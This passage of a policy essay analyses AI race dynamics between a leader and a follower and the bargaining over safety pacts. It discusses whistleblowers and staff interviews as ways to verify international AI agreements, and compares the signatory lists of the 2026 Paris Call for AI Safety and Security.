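If both sides know the size of the lead, the leader can't raise its level of precautions, s, above Δ/e (the lead divided by the hostility) without losing first place. With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 0.4, the chance of a disaster is 50%. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the hostility to 0.2 would allow full precautions. If cutting ties with China doubled both the lead and the hostility, the risk would not change.

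The model is also an argument against open contact, because in it developers take more risks when they know more about each other's progress. A friendly conversation that reveals how close a rival is could therefore do harm. These results are based on the assumptions that there is only one winner, that safety always slows development and that the follower can't respond to a lead by spending more. The model also leaves out the possibility of an agreement.

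Whether a lead makes an agreement easier depends on what the two sides can divide. Suppose winning the race is worth 1, and losing or a disaster is worth 0. Racing carries a 20 percent chance of disaster, and a pact would remove that risk and split the benefits equally, giving each side 0.5. If each side has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each, so both prefer the pact. If one side has an 80 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to that side, so it refuses the pact.

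Both sides would still prefer a 70–30 split to racing, which is worth only 0.16 to the weaker side. But the weaker side must trust the leader to hand over its share later, when the leader may be too strong to punish. Someone who thinks a lead helps therefore assumes that the benefits can be divided and that the leader's promises are credible. Those who think a lead makes rivals race harder assume that the follower can still catch up, or would rather take a large risk than depend on the leader's promise.

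The history of nuclear weapons supports neither view clearly. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly and proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The two countries agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. Yet they had banned most nuclear tests in 1963, when the United States still had a large lead.

### Staff as a way to verify an agreement

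An AI agreement would be hard to check from outside. Satellite images can show a data centre but not whether it is training a forbidden model. The staff usually know, and several proposals would draw on their knowledge. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes whistleblowers among ten possible methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, three of which depend on personnel. Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspectors to question staff at the sites they visit.

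Simple arithmetic explains the appeal. If n people know about a violation and each independently has a probability p of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 200 people know and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one reports is 87 percent. It falls to 18 percent if only 20 people know, or if each is ten times less likely to report. As AI systems take over more of the labs' research, fewer people may know what a lab is doing, which would make relying on such reports less effective.

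In practice, people's decisions to stay silent aren't independent, because they share the same fears. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The programme stayed largely hidden until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected during a trip to Paris. Travel abroad gives scientists a chance to speak, so a state's rivals could reasonably see strict exit controls on its AI researchers as a warning sign, even if the government only wants to stop them from taking jobs abroad.

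The current distribution of researchers would make verification lopsided. Many people from China work in American labs and universities, while very few Americans work in Chinese ones. If each government relied on its own citizens abroad for information, China would have far more potential informants. Such a system would also give American employers a reason to suspect every Chinese employee, and might destroy the ties it depended on. A safer design would let employees of any nationality report to an international body that both governments recognise. National laws would have to change for this to work. California's new whistleblower protections, for example, do not cover reports to foreign or international organisations.

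### Who signed the Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 takes a small step in this direction. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and developers commit to shutdown mechanisms that also work during training and internal use. The signatories recognise the value of sharing news of serious incidents, including between companies. The Dutch government's version also calls for urgent results on "verification", but the same passage in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word. Neither version explains how verification would work.

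The two governments also published different lists of signatories. Three countries appear only on the Dutch list, which may be because the Canadian list was still being updated, according to its page. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, appears only on the Canadian list, and the updating does not explain that difference.

| | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway; on the Dutch list also Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone | United States, China |
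| Companies | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Synthesia; on the Canadian list also Sakana AI | Google, Meta; neither list includes a leading Chinese lab |

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks, but the US did not sign the declaration, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). China has proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The US and China, where about three quarters of leading AI researchers work, are therefore both outside the declaration. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed even though the US government has not. Google DeepMind has its head office in the UK, which has signed according to the Dutch list, but its parent company has not signed.
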